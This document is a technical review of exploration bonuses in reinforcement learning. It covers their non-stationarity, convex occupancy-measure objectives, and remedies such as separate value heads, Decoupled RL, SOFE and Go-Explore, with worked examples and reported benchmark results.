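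The third cause is that some bonuses reset between episodes. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with the agent's lifelong experience, from episodic bonuses, which start again every episode. Suppose an episodic bonus is 1 for the first visit to a square in each episode and 0 for later visits. The bonus for that square drops to 0 after the first visit and returns to 1 when the next episode starts. The thousandth episode therefore offers the same bonuses as the first, whereas a global bonus for the same square would be close to 0 by then.

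Whether a global or an episodic bonus works better depends on how much the episodes have in common. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, trained agents to cross a series of rooms with lava walls, using bonuses based on counts of the agent's position. When every episode used the same map, agents averaged a reward of 0.99 with the global bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. When each episode's map was drawn from a set of ten, they averaged 0.02 with the global bonus and 0.78 with the episodic one. With the global bonus, the agent had used up the bonus for a position on one map before it needed to explore the same position on another.

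Resetting the bonus each episode can also hinder exploration. In a level with several corridors, only one may have a reward at the end, and an episode may be just long enough to walk down one of them. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so the agent has no reason to switch after a failure. A global bonus runs out in the corridors the agent has already tried, which gives it a reason to try the others. In a game level with many dead ends, agents averaged 0.96 with the global bonus and 0.10 with the episodic one, with very uneven results between runs.

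The length of the memory matters, but so does what the agent counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the global bonus reached 0.99 in the lava rooms even though no map ever repeated. Unlike positions, the messages mean the same thing on every map.

A single bonus can change for all three reasons. NovelD, which both Malegaonkar and Henaff describe, rewards the agent for moving to a state with a higher random-network error than the one it just left, but only on its first visit to the new state in that episode. The bonus depends on where the agent has been, on the predictor's training, and on a list of visited states that the algorithm clears at the start of each episode.

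### Intrinsic rewards that stay fixed, and extrinsic ones that don't

The argument from novelty does not apply to every intrinsic reward. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows that empowerment (the agent's influence over what happens next) is a function from states to numbers once the probabilities of the possible outcomes are given. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment also does not depend on the agent's policy.

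On an open grid, for example, four possible moves lead to four different squares, so the agent's empowerment one step ahead is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the end of a dead-end corridor, three of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are only two outcomes and the empowerment is 1 bit. These numbers are the same on the first visit and the thousandth. But if the agent has to learn how its world works, its estimate of its empowerment will change as its model improves.

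A prediction error stops changing if the designer stops training the predictor. This happens in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) trains the predictor on the recorded data beforehand, then uses its error as a penalty to discourage actions unlike those in the data. The penalty has the same formula as the exploration bonus, but with the sign reversed and φ held fixed. Even a predictor that keeps training may still make errors where outcomes are random, so the bonus there may not fade.

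Extrinsic rewards can also be non-stationary. When several agents learn together, the reward for an action can depend on the other agents' policies, which keep changing. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also discusses environments that change in response to the agent's own behaviour. For example, if the extrinsic reward is the size of a day's catch, the same fishing trip yields a smaller reward once the agent has depleted the fish. That reward becomes stationary if the state includes the number of fish left, just as the bonus in the two-room example would if the state included the visit counts.

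## Could a fixed reward express the wish to explore?

A visit-count bonus changes because the agent gains experience. Some exploration goals would need a changing reward even if the agent already knew exactly how its environment works. This is because the return from a fixed reward is a linear function of how the agent spends its time, while these goals are nonlinear functions of it.

### Return and the occupancy measure

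The occupancy measure of a policy, d(s, a), is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Suppose an agent spends 30% of its time on an action worth 2 and 70% on an action worth 1. Its average reward per step is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. In general,

average reward = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove that the same formula works with discounting, provided that earlier steps count for more in the shares. The sum then equals the return multiplied by 1 − γ.

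Because the formula is linear, moving 1% of the agent's time from one action to another changes the average reward by the same amount however the agent already divides its time. Under an instruction such as "spread your time evenly", though, spending an extra 1% on an action helps if the agent rarely takes it and hurts if it is already the action the agent takes most often.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the occupancy measures an agent can achieve as a solid with flat faces. Every corner of the solid belongs to a deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses actions at random. A fixed reward defines a direction, and the best policies are the points furthest in that direction. At least one of those points is always a corner, so every fixed reward has a deterministic policy among its best. If a goal can only be reached by a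 policy that chooses actions at random, no fixed reward can make that policy the only best one.

### Two levers

In the smallest case, an agent has one state and two levers, and the goal is to pull each lever equally often. Let p be the share of pulls that go to lever 1. With fixed rewards r₁ and r₂, the average reward is

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂

If r₁ and r₂ differ, the best policy is always to pull the lever with the larger reward. If they are equal, every policy earns the same, so an agent that never pulls lever 2 does as well as one that divides its pulls evenly.

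The usual measure of how evenly the agent divides its pulls is entropy:

H(d) = −Σ d(a) log d(a)

With natural logarithms, H is 0 for an agent that pulls only one lever, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0.69 for an even split, which is the maximum. To raise H, the designer can pay for each lever according to how much H would rise if the agent pulled that lever slightly more often. This is the gradient of H, which works out as −log d(a) − 1. The −1 is the same for both levers and cannot affect the choice between them, so the reward is

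r(a) = −log d(a)

If the agent pulls lever 1 on 90% of its turns, the reward is about 0.11 for lever 1 and about 2.30 for lever 2, so the agent should switch to lever 2. If it then pulls lever 2 on 90% of its turns, the two rewards swap and it should switch back.

At the even split, both levers give a reward of 0.69, so every policy again has the same expected reward. A designer who worked out this final reward in advance and fixed it would gain nothing. The agent would have no reason to keep to the even split, because the rewards would stay the same if it drifted away. Unlike a count bonus, the changing reward does not fade to zero, so the agent always has a reason to correct an imbalance.

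### Convex Markov decision processes

Zahavy and colleagues study the problem of minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the occupancy measure, which they call a convex Markov decision process. Maximising entropy is one such problem, since −H is convex. They prove that for some of these problems, no stationary reward has exactly the same best policies as the original goal. The proof is the argument about corners, that any fixed reward has a deterministic policy among its best, while for some goals no deterministic policy is optimal. Adding the task's own reward to the entropy doesn't remove this difficulty, because the sum of a linear function and a curved one is still curved.

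A fixed reward can still work in some environments. In a ring of three rooms where the agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise, a fixed reward of 1 for each clockwise step makes the agent circle forever and spend a third of its time in each room. The levers are harder because the agent can divide its pulls evenly only by mixing two actions in the same state.

The result also holds for goals other than novelty. In imitation learning, for example, the goal can be to match an expert's occupancy measure, dᴱ, and the corresponding reward is dᴱ − d. If the expert pulls lever 1 70% of the time and the agent pulls it 90% of the time, the reward is −0.2 for lever 1 and 0.2 for lever 2. This reward changes with how often the agent pulls each lever, even though neither lever is new to it.

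The changing reward can also be written as a fixed rule. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) builds on a proof by Geist and colleagues that each of these problems is equivalent to a game with a very large population. The reward in this game depends on the state, the action and the occupancy measure of the whole population. In the lever example, the reward for lever a is always −log d(a), where d(a) is the share of the population at that lever, so the reward falls as the lever gets more crowded. Each member therefore does best by choosing the less crowded lever, and nobody can gain by switching once half the population is at each.

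### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues solve a convex problem with ordinary reinforcement learning by turning it into a game between two players. The policy player chooses how to act and tries to maximize the total reward, while the reward player sets the rewards and tries to minimize that total.

With the levers, the reward player guesses the shares q(1) and q(2) of the agent's pulls and sets the reward for lever a to −log q(a), so a lever it expects the agent to pull often gives little reward. For any given habits d, the agent's average reward is lowest when the guess is correct, q = d. That lowest average is −Σ d(a) log d(a), which is the entropy H(d), so the agent is sure to receive at least H(d) on average whatever the guess. The agent can guarantee itself an average of 0.69 by dividing its pulls evenly, which is more than any other policy guarantees.

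The general version rests on the fact that a convex curve is, at every point, as high as the highest of its tangent lines:

f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)]

Here f is the function to minimise, λ is the slope of a tangent line, and f*(λ), the Fenchel conjugate of f, sets the line's height. For a fixed λ, the expression in brackets is linear in d, so the policy player solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

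The simplest version of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with any policy and measure its occupancy.
2. Average the occupancies of all the policies so far, and set the reward to the gradient of the goal at that average. For the levers, this is −log of each lever's average share.
3. Hold this reward fixed and train a policy that is best for it.
4. Measure the new policy's occupancy, add it to the list and return to step 2.
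5. After a chosen number of rounds, output the average occupancy.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) had already used a method of this kind to spread an agent's time over the states of an environment without extrinsic reward. It modifies the entropy by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, because the reward −log d would otherwise be infinite for a state that the agent never visits.

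The table follows the levers for six policies, starting from one that pulls lever 1 90% of the time.

| Policy | Its share on lever 1 | Average share so far | Next reward, lever 1 | Next reward, lever 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

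The average share reaches 0.499 after 100 policies, but the individual policies never improve. From the second onwards, each one pulls only one lever, so its entropy is zero. This happens because the agent trains on a fixed reward in step 3, and a fixed reward that differs between levers always favours one of them.

### Why the average converges

The proof compares each player's results with the best single choice it could have made in hindsight. The difference per round is the player's average regret. Let the reward player's average regret be at most δ and the policy player's at most ε.

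In hindsight, the reward player's best single guess would have been the agent's average habits, d̄, which would have given a reward of H(d̄) per round. The actual reward per round was therefore at most H(d̄) + δ.

The policy player could have used the best policy, d*, in every round. Since d* guarantees at least H(d*) against any guess, the actual payout was at least H(d*) − ε. Putting the two together gives

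H(d̄) ≥ H(d*) − ε − δ

As both regrets shrink, the entropy of the average occupancy approaches its maximum. This works because reward is linear in occupancy, so for any fixed guess, the average reward across the individual policies equals the reward for their average occupancy. The argument doesn't establish anything about the last policy alone.

Zahavy and colleagues give algorithms for both players whose regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. In some of these algorithms, the agent updates its policy only once per round instead of training to completion. Such guarantees can be very loose. For two states and an error of 0.1, the formula of Hazan and colleagues requires about 340,000 rounds, although in the lever example the average already has an error below 0.1 after two policies.

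To act on the average, an agent can pick one of the stored policies at random and keep following it. It can also combine them into one policy, but it must average their occupancies rather than their action probabilities. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in a kitchen and always turns left there, while another spends 10% of its time there and always turns right. The combined policy must turn left on 90% of its kitchen visits, because 90% of those visits come from the first policy.

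Storing old policies takes a lot of memory, and measuring their occupancies takes repeated trial runs. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these runs by calculating long-run occupancies from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes how the environment moves between states. The calculation solves a slightly modified version of the entropy goal, and repeating it brings the policy closer to solving the original goal. Kulkarni tested the method on grid worlds without randomness.

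Most deep reinforcement learning keeps only the latest neural network, which the theorem does not cover. Smaller steps can help. If the lever agent shifted its policy only slightly towards the lever with the higher reward each time, with rewards based on its current policy, its latest policy would itself settle at the even split. This is not guaranteed for neural networks in general. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the relation between a network's parameters and its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so results from convex optimisation need not apply. Even recent theory is often about the average policy rather than the latest one. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves its guarantee for a mixture of policies, although it cites work that gives guarantees for the last policy in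 problems with explicit constraints.

### Even on average, uneven in every run

Occupancy is an average over infinitely many runs, so it describes exploration only weakly. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose a lever, then pulls that lever for the rest of the run, has a perfectly even occupancy measure, although it never tries both levers in the same run. An agent that picks one of the stored one-lever policies at random also never tries both, and its occupancy measure is very nearly even.

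Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, separate two goals that most earlier work had treated as one: the entropy of the average run and the average entropy of a run. For a linear goal the two are always equal, so ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore the difference. For entropy, the second is never larger than the first and is often smaller. An agent that tosses a coin before every pull to choose between two levers scores 0.69 on the first goal. On the second it scores 0.35 if a run lasts two pulls, since half of its runs use the same lever twice, and 0.64 if a run lasts ten. An agent that alternates between the levers scores 0.69 on both.

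Alternating requires memory of the last pull. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit both. A memoryless agent can do no better than choose a room at random each time it is in the middle, so it visits the same room twice in half of its runs. An agent with memory can visit one room and then the other. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that memory doesn't help with the first goal, because some memoryless policy matches the occupancy of any policy with memory. For the second goal, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, and memoryless policies generally do worse.

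Longer runs don't always close the gap. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that the gap disappears in endless runs if all steps count equally and the agent always ends up circulating in the same part of the environment. The gap can persist if a one-way door traps the agent in one of two parts, because each run then covers only one of them. It can also persist with discounting, because the early steps dominate the result however long the run continues.

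Some goals concern how probability is spread across states at each moment, rather than the average or typical run. In *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) study the goal of keeping this distribution concentrated at every moment, as with drug molecules moving through the body. They prove that memoryless policies are not always enough and that choosing actions at random can help. In one four-state example, choosing a particular action 70% of the time meets the target, but neither deterministic policy does.

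Visiting states evenly can also be the wrong goal. In a three-state example by Viteri and colleagues, one action reveals how the environment works, but no policy that maximises the entropy of state visits takes it.

### A fixed reward for an agent with a record

The proof that no fixed reward works applies only to rewards that depend on just the current state and action. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues remove that limit by treating the whole history so far as the state. The reward is zero until the run ends, and then equals the entropy of that run. With two pulls, the agent receives 0.69 if it pulled two different levers, in either order, and nothing if it pulled the same lever twice. This reward never changes, and the best policy under it is to pull the other lever the second time.

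A fixed reward can express the wish to explore within a run, but it has to depend on the history of pulls. With two levers, there are more than two million possible histories of up to 20 pulls, and the number doubles with each further pull. The reward is also sparse, since it arrives only at the end, and sparse rewards are the problem that exploration bonuses are supposed to solve.

When the lever task is undiscounted, the agent can replace the history with two counts, which cuts the number of states from two million to 231. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses a similar running record for discounted tasks. Discounting makes the order of visits matter, so every history has its own record and the number of states does not fall. The record is still easy to update at each step. The paper also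 proves that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard, even for smooth convex goals, so there is almost certainly no efficient method for every case.

Approximate methods can still do better than ignoring the history. Santos and colleagues gave the running record to a planner that simulated thousands of possible futures before each action. On FrozenLake, a small grid-crossing task, the planner scored 0.40 on a measure of uneven coverage (lower is better), compared with 0.48 for the best policy for the average run and 0.51 for random behaviour. The planner needs a simulator of the environment, and its record grows with the number of states and actions. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli suggest remembering only the last few steps. In a three-state version of their two rooms, an agent that remembers two steps can do as well as one that remembers the whole run.

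## What does a changing reward do to learning, and what helps?

The planner on FrozenLake kept a record of everything it had done, but few agents do. Most learn value estimates and a policy from recent rewards while the bonus is still changing. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* points out that the usual convergence guarantees for learning assume a fixed reward. When the reward changes, an agent may act on outdated bonuses, give the bonus too much or too little weight, lack the information it needs to predict the bonus, or fail to get back to places it hasn't finished exploring.

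### Value estimates lag behind the bonus

Many learning algorithms update a value estimate by moving it part of the way towards the latest result:

V ← V + α(b − V)

Here V is the estimate, b is the bonus the agent has just received, and α is the learning rate. A small learning rate averages out chance variation but makes the estimate slow to follow a falling bonus. Suppose α is 0.1, the estimate for a room is 1 after the first visit, and the bonus for the nth visit is 1/√n.

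| Visit | Bonus | Estimate after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

By the tenth visit, the estimate is twice the bonus. If another room reliably gives 0.5, an agent that used the current bonus would switch to that room after four visits, because the fifth earns only 0.45. The agent with the lagging estimate switches only after fifteen. A learning rate of 0.5 would bring the estimate down to 0.34 by the tenth visit, but it would make the estimate jump around whenever outcomes are random.

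The error spreads to other states, because the estimate for a door depends on the estimate for the room behind it. The door can therefore keep a high value long after the room has become familiar. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue that this makes agents explore too much and that they may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Their algorithm stores the agent's experience and recalculates the bonuses after every episode, so that it does not learn from outdated ones. They report that this speeds up learning.

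Another option is to give the policy more experience before the bonus runs out. Burda and colleagues ran many copies of Montezuma's Revenge in parallel and trained the policy on all of the experience. They trained the predictor network on a fixed amount of experience per update, so the bonus fell at the same rate however many copies were running. Agents with a memory reached a mean score of 10,070 with 1,024 copies, compared with 7,570 with 32 copies, even after the smaller runs were given extra training time. But the larger runs still processed about ten times as many frames in total, which would probably have helped with a fixed reward too.

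### Separate estimates for the two rewards

When an agent learns a single estimate for the sum e + βi, old bonuses become mixed into its estimate of how well it can do at the task. Morere and Ramos instead learn two estimates, Q for the extrinsic reward and U for the bonus, and combine them only when the agent chooses an action. The agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κU(s, a)

The weight κ plays the same role as β, but the designer can change it at any time with immediate effect. Setting κ to zero gives a policy based only on the extrinsic reward. Changing β in a summed reward affects only future rewards, because the estimate already includes the earlier bonuses.

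Morere and Ramos compared the two designs, separate estimates and a summed reward, using the same learning algorithm, learning rate (0.1) and bonus. One task was Taxi, in which the agent has to pick up a passenger on a small grid and drop them off at the right place. Exploration stopped once the agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Agents with separate estimates took 111 episodes on average to reach this point, and agents with a summed reward took 242. After that, the average return was 0.08 with separate estimates and −33.26 with the sum, because the summed agents were still acting on old bonuses. The bonus was 0 the first time the agent tried an action in a state and −1 every time after that. Because it changed only once for each action in a state, the experiment shows the harm from mixing two rewards more clearly than the harm from a reward that keeps changing.

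Burda and colleagues had made the same division inside a neural network. Their agent's network has two outputs, called value heads, one of which estimates the extrinsic return and the other the intrinsic return. Because a return is a sum of rewards, adding the two estimates gives an estimate of the total. Burda and colleagues expected separate heads to help even when both rewards were treated the same way, because each reward would provide its own training signal and only the bonus was non-stationary. But in Montezuma's Revenge, a single estimate did slightly better than two when both rewards were episodic, meaning that the return stopped counting rewards at "game over".

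Burda and colleagues kept the two value heads because a single estimate cannot apply different rules to the two rewards, such as whether they carry over when an episode ends. In their example, a player attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If the bonus stops counting at game over, a player who fails loses all future novelty, which encourages too much caution. If it carries over into the next game, the player loses only the time needed to get back. The extrinsic reward can't safely carry over, because an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose the game on purpose and repeat this forever. Agents with a bonus that carried over found more rooms than agents with an episodic bonus, although their average scores were similar.

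The extrinsic reward and the exploration bonus can also have different discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, and with 0.999 it counts for about 74%. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the factor for the extrinsic reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising it for the bonus as well made them worse.

A later study, *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), reached a different result on whether the two heads themselves help. It tested several bonuses in a maze game where the only reward is at the goal. Two heads did better than a summed reward, both when every episode used the same maze and when the mazes came from a set of 200. With 200 mazes, however, agents with a bonus did little better than an agent without one, which reached the goal about half the time. The games, the bonuses and many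 settings differed from those of Burda and colleagues, so it is unclear why the results disagree.

In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) used separate estimates to let the agent pursue only the random network bonus for part of an episode and only the extrinsic reward for the rest. Across seven Atari games, this did better than pursuing both rewards at every step or choosing one of them for a whole episode. They also found that training a head for the intrinsic reward changed the results of agents that never acted on it, because the extra prediction task affects what the shared network learns. Some of the effect of a second head may therefore be unrelated to exploration.

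### The size of the bonus drifts

The weight β has to suit the sizes of both rewards, but the intrinsic reward keeps changing. If the extrinsic reward is 1 and the average prediction error falls from 2 to 0.02 during training, then with β = 0.5 the average bonus falls from the size of the extrinsic reward to a hundredth of it. In another game the errors may start at 200, and the same β would make the extrinsic reward irrelevant.

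Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate to prevent this. At any moment, all bonuses are divided by the same number, so the division does not change which of two screens has the larger bonus. But it can undo some of the fading. If every bonus falls to a tenth of its former size and the running estimate falls by the same factor, the divided bonuses return to their old size. How much fading remains depends on how quickly old rewards stop affecting the running estimate.

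Yuan and colleagues compared this method with two others in Super Mario Bros, using agents that learned from the bonus alone. Rescaling the bonus to lie between 0 and 1 improved most of the exploration methods they tested. Some did better without normalisation, and the best settings they found for random network distillation used none. Normalisation makes β easier to choose for a new task, but it does not reliably improve learning.

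Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, tested how learning depends on the weight given to the bonus and how fast the bonus fades. They varied the weight from 0.01 to 100. Separately, they varied the speed of fading, which for a count-based bonus meant changing how much each visit added to the count, again from 0.01 to 100. At the top setting, one visit reduced the bonus as much as a hundred normal visits. Ordinary agents were highly sensitive to both settings, and at many values they learned much less or nothing at all.

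One of the two test problems was a ten-row Deep Sea. The other was Hallway, a corridor that Schäfer and colleagues designed so that exploring conflicts with doing well. The agent starts at the left end and gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal, then another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. The corridor may continue beyond the goal, and a bonus for new places rewards the agent for walking on, even though the best policy is to stop at the goal. Learning in Hallway depended even more on careful tuning than in Deep Sea.

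Researchers usually handle this sensitivity by trying many settings and reporting the best. Schäfer and colleagues object that such a search is itself a form of exploration. If an experimenter tries fifty settings and one happens to steer the agent to the goal, some of the success that the paper attributes to the bonus is due to the search.

### One policy to explore and another to do the task

Their remedy, Decoupled RL, goes further than separate value estimates by training two policies. The exploration policy chooses all the actions during training and learns from the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. The exploitation policy learns from the same experience, using only the extrinsic rewards. After training, the experimenters test the exploitation policy. Since that policy never trains on the intrinsic reward, the designer doesn't need to fade that reward out.

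In the small Deep Sea, two of the three decoupled agents came close to the best possible return at almost every weight on the bonus. The third remained sensitive to the weight, especially when it was large. In Hallway the improvement was slight, and no agent learned much when the weight was very large or very small. In some of the harder tasks, decoupled agents reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents.

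Decoupling creates a problem of its own, because the exploitation policy has to learn from actions the exploration policy chose. The usual correction multiplies each update by the exploitation policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the exploration policy's. If those probabilities are 90% and 1%, the ratio is 90, and a single lucky or unlucky sample can distort the policy. Schäfer and colleagues found that these ratios were unstable and that this instability coincided with some of the sudden drops in return. Adding a penalty for divergence between the two policies made returns steadier.

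One of the decoupled agents avoids these ratios by using a deep Q-network (DQN), which can learn from another policy's actions without correction. It did well in Deep Sea, but with a count-based bonus its average return in Hallway was negative on every version of the task.

They also trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone. In the small Deep Sea, the exploitation policy still learned to reach the goal, although the exploration policy never earned high returns. In Hallway, the two policies diverged more, which appeared to make the exploitation policy perform worse.

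Decoupling protects only the exploitation policy from the changing reward. The exploration policy still has to learn from that reward, and the exploitation policy can learn only from what the exploration policy finds.

### The agent cannot see what determines its bonus

In the two-room example, the right choice depended on visit counts that the agent could not see. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* treats this as a problem of hidden state. When the bonus depends on φ, the record of past experience, φ is part of the problem's true state, but an agent that observes only its surroundings cannot see it.

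The paper illustrates the difficulty using a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. Suppose that lever 1 gives a reward of 1 on odd steps, lever 2 gives 1 on even steps, and all other pulls give nothing. An agent with no memory and no clock averages 0.5 whatever it does. If the agent can see whether the step is odd or even, it can earn 1 on every step.

The harm from an exploration bonus depends on how quickly the hidden part changes. Late in training, a lifelong table of counts hardly changes during one episode, so the agent has time to adapt between episodes. An episodic bonus changes at every step, so a policy without memory has the same problem as the memoryless agent that started between two rooms and often visited the same room twice.

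A memory could supply the missing information. Malegaonkar and colleagues describe episodic bonuses and the design of the agent's memory as structurally coupled, so a bonus that suits one kind of memory may not suit another. Yuan and colleagues got results consistent with this when they gave agents an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM helped with RIDE, a bonus that shrinks when the agent returns to a state within the same episode, but lowered scores with some other bonuses. They point out that the LSTM carries information about the current episode, while most of these bonuses depend on all of training.

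The more direct remedy is to show φ to the agent. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* calls this method SOFE, for "stationary objectives for exploration". It works in three steps:

1. Identify the numbers that determine the bonus. For a count-based bonus these are the visit counts, and for the elliptical bonus E3B they are the entries of the matrix C.
2. Give those numbers to the agent's network at every step, along with the normal observation.
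3. Train the agent on the same bonus as before, with an ordinary algorithm.

The bonus is now a fixed function of what the agent observes. The method requires that each new φ depend only on the old φ and the latest step. Counts meet this requirement because each visit adds one to a single entry.

However, the method makes the set of states much larger. In a maze of only 100 squares, the list of squares the agent has visited can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. No agent could learn a separate value for each, so the method relies on a neural network to treat similar lists alike. The paper's hypothesis is that networks are better at this than at learning from a changing reward.

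The closest test of that hypothesis used a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated actions. The experimenters trained some agents with no bonus, some with a count-based bonus, and some with the same bonus and the counts as an extra input. Without a bonus, no agent found the goal during training. PPO, PPO with an LSTM, and A2C (a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together) came close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts. Seeing the counts helped even the LSTM agent, which could in principle have learned to keep count by itself.

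SOFE also improved coverage on a large three-dimensional game map, where the agents learned from the bonus alone. With E3B, agents that could see the matrix C explored more of 100 simulated apartments that they had not encountered in training. In a maze game where the layout and artwork changed every episode, E3B consistently reached the goal only with SOFE. E3B could already solve another task, a series of rooms in the game MiniHack, without SOFE.

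Another experiment suggests why the counts are useful. The experimenters gave trained agents a false table that marked every square except one as visited, and the agents went straight to the unmarked square. They had learned to use the table to decide where to go next. SOFE therefore makes the reward predictable and also shows the agent where the unexplored places are. That information would help an agent explore even if a changing reward did no harm to learning, so the improvement does not measure that harm.

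### SOFE and Decoupled RL in Deep Sea

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* also compares SOFE with Decoupled RL in Deep Sea, where the best possible return is 0.99. The table below adds the ordinary agents that Schäfer and colleagues trained on the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. All agents in the table used count-based bonuses.

| Algorithm | Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
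|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Decoupled RL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| DQN | SOFE | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| A2C | Summed reward | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| A2C | Decoupled RL | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A2C | SOFE | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PPO | Summed reward | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| PPO | Decoupled RL | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
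| PPO | SOFE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With DQN, SOFE scored lower than Decoupled RL at size 14 (0.78 to 0.95) but higher at the three largest sizes, including 0.42 to 0.10 at size 30. The paper concludes that SOFE does better on the harder versions while being the simpler method. However, that result holds consistently only for DQN, since with A2C, Decoupled RL scored higher at four of the five sizes.

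Results from agents trained on a plain summed reward weaken the case for both remedies. With A2C and PPO, the summed reward scored higher than SOFE in nine of ten comparisons. At size 20, plain A2C with a count-based bonus scored 0.74, more than any agent with either remedy. At size 30, plain PPO beat every decoupled agent. SOFE's best results came with DQN, but neither paper's table includes a DQN agent trained on the plain sum, so the advantage may come partly from DQN itself.

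These comparisons are rough. The two papers used different code, and the scores varied a lot. At size 30, for example, SOFE's score of 0.42 had a standard deviation of 0.33. In the decoupled agents, the algorithm named in the table trained only the exploitation policy, while A2C always trained the exploration policy. Schäfer and colleagues also averaged their scores over all of training, so a low score can result from slow learning as well as failure.

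### Detachment

An agent uses up a bonus by visiting the places that provide it, so the bonus can also disappear from the route to a place that still needs exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore* and describe intrinsic reward as a consumable resource.

In one example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It happens to explore the western maze first and gets halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the eastern maze, where everything is new, and it stays until it has explored all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers a large bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the path to it. The agent's neural network has also trained on the eastern maze for so long that it has probably forgotten the western one, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent would have to relearn the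 route without a bonus to guide it.

Aubret and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of value estimates. The agent would need to keep a correct estimate for a distant region it no longer visits. Detachment happens because the agent loses track of a bonus that is still there, which differs from the harm done by a lagging estimate that reflects an old bonus for too long.

A designer could let the bonus grow back after a while, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the agent could then repeat the same cycle endlessly, exploring half of one maze and abandoning it for the other. Storing old experience and training on it repeatedly could in theory prevent the forgetting, but the store would have to be very large, and large stores make training less stable.

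Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive instead. It groups similar game screens into cells by shrinking each screen to a tiny greyscale image, and for every cell it stores a way to get there. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, usually favouring those that seem promising.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
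4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

In Go-Explore, every cell always has some chance of being chosen, so the algorithm cannot permanently abandon the western maze. In Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged more than 43,000 points without built-in knowledge of the game, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods that used a bonus.

Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that detachment limited the earlier methods. The score does not establish this, because Go-Explore also returned to cells by restoring a saved state of the game, which most agents cannot do, and afterwards trained a policy to imitate the best routes. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that can return by following a learned policy instead. It reached 97,728 points, so restoring saved states is not essential to the method's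 success.

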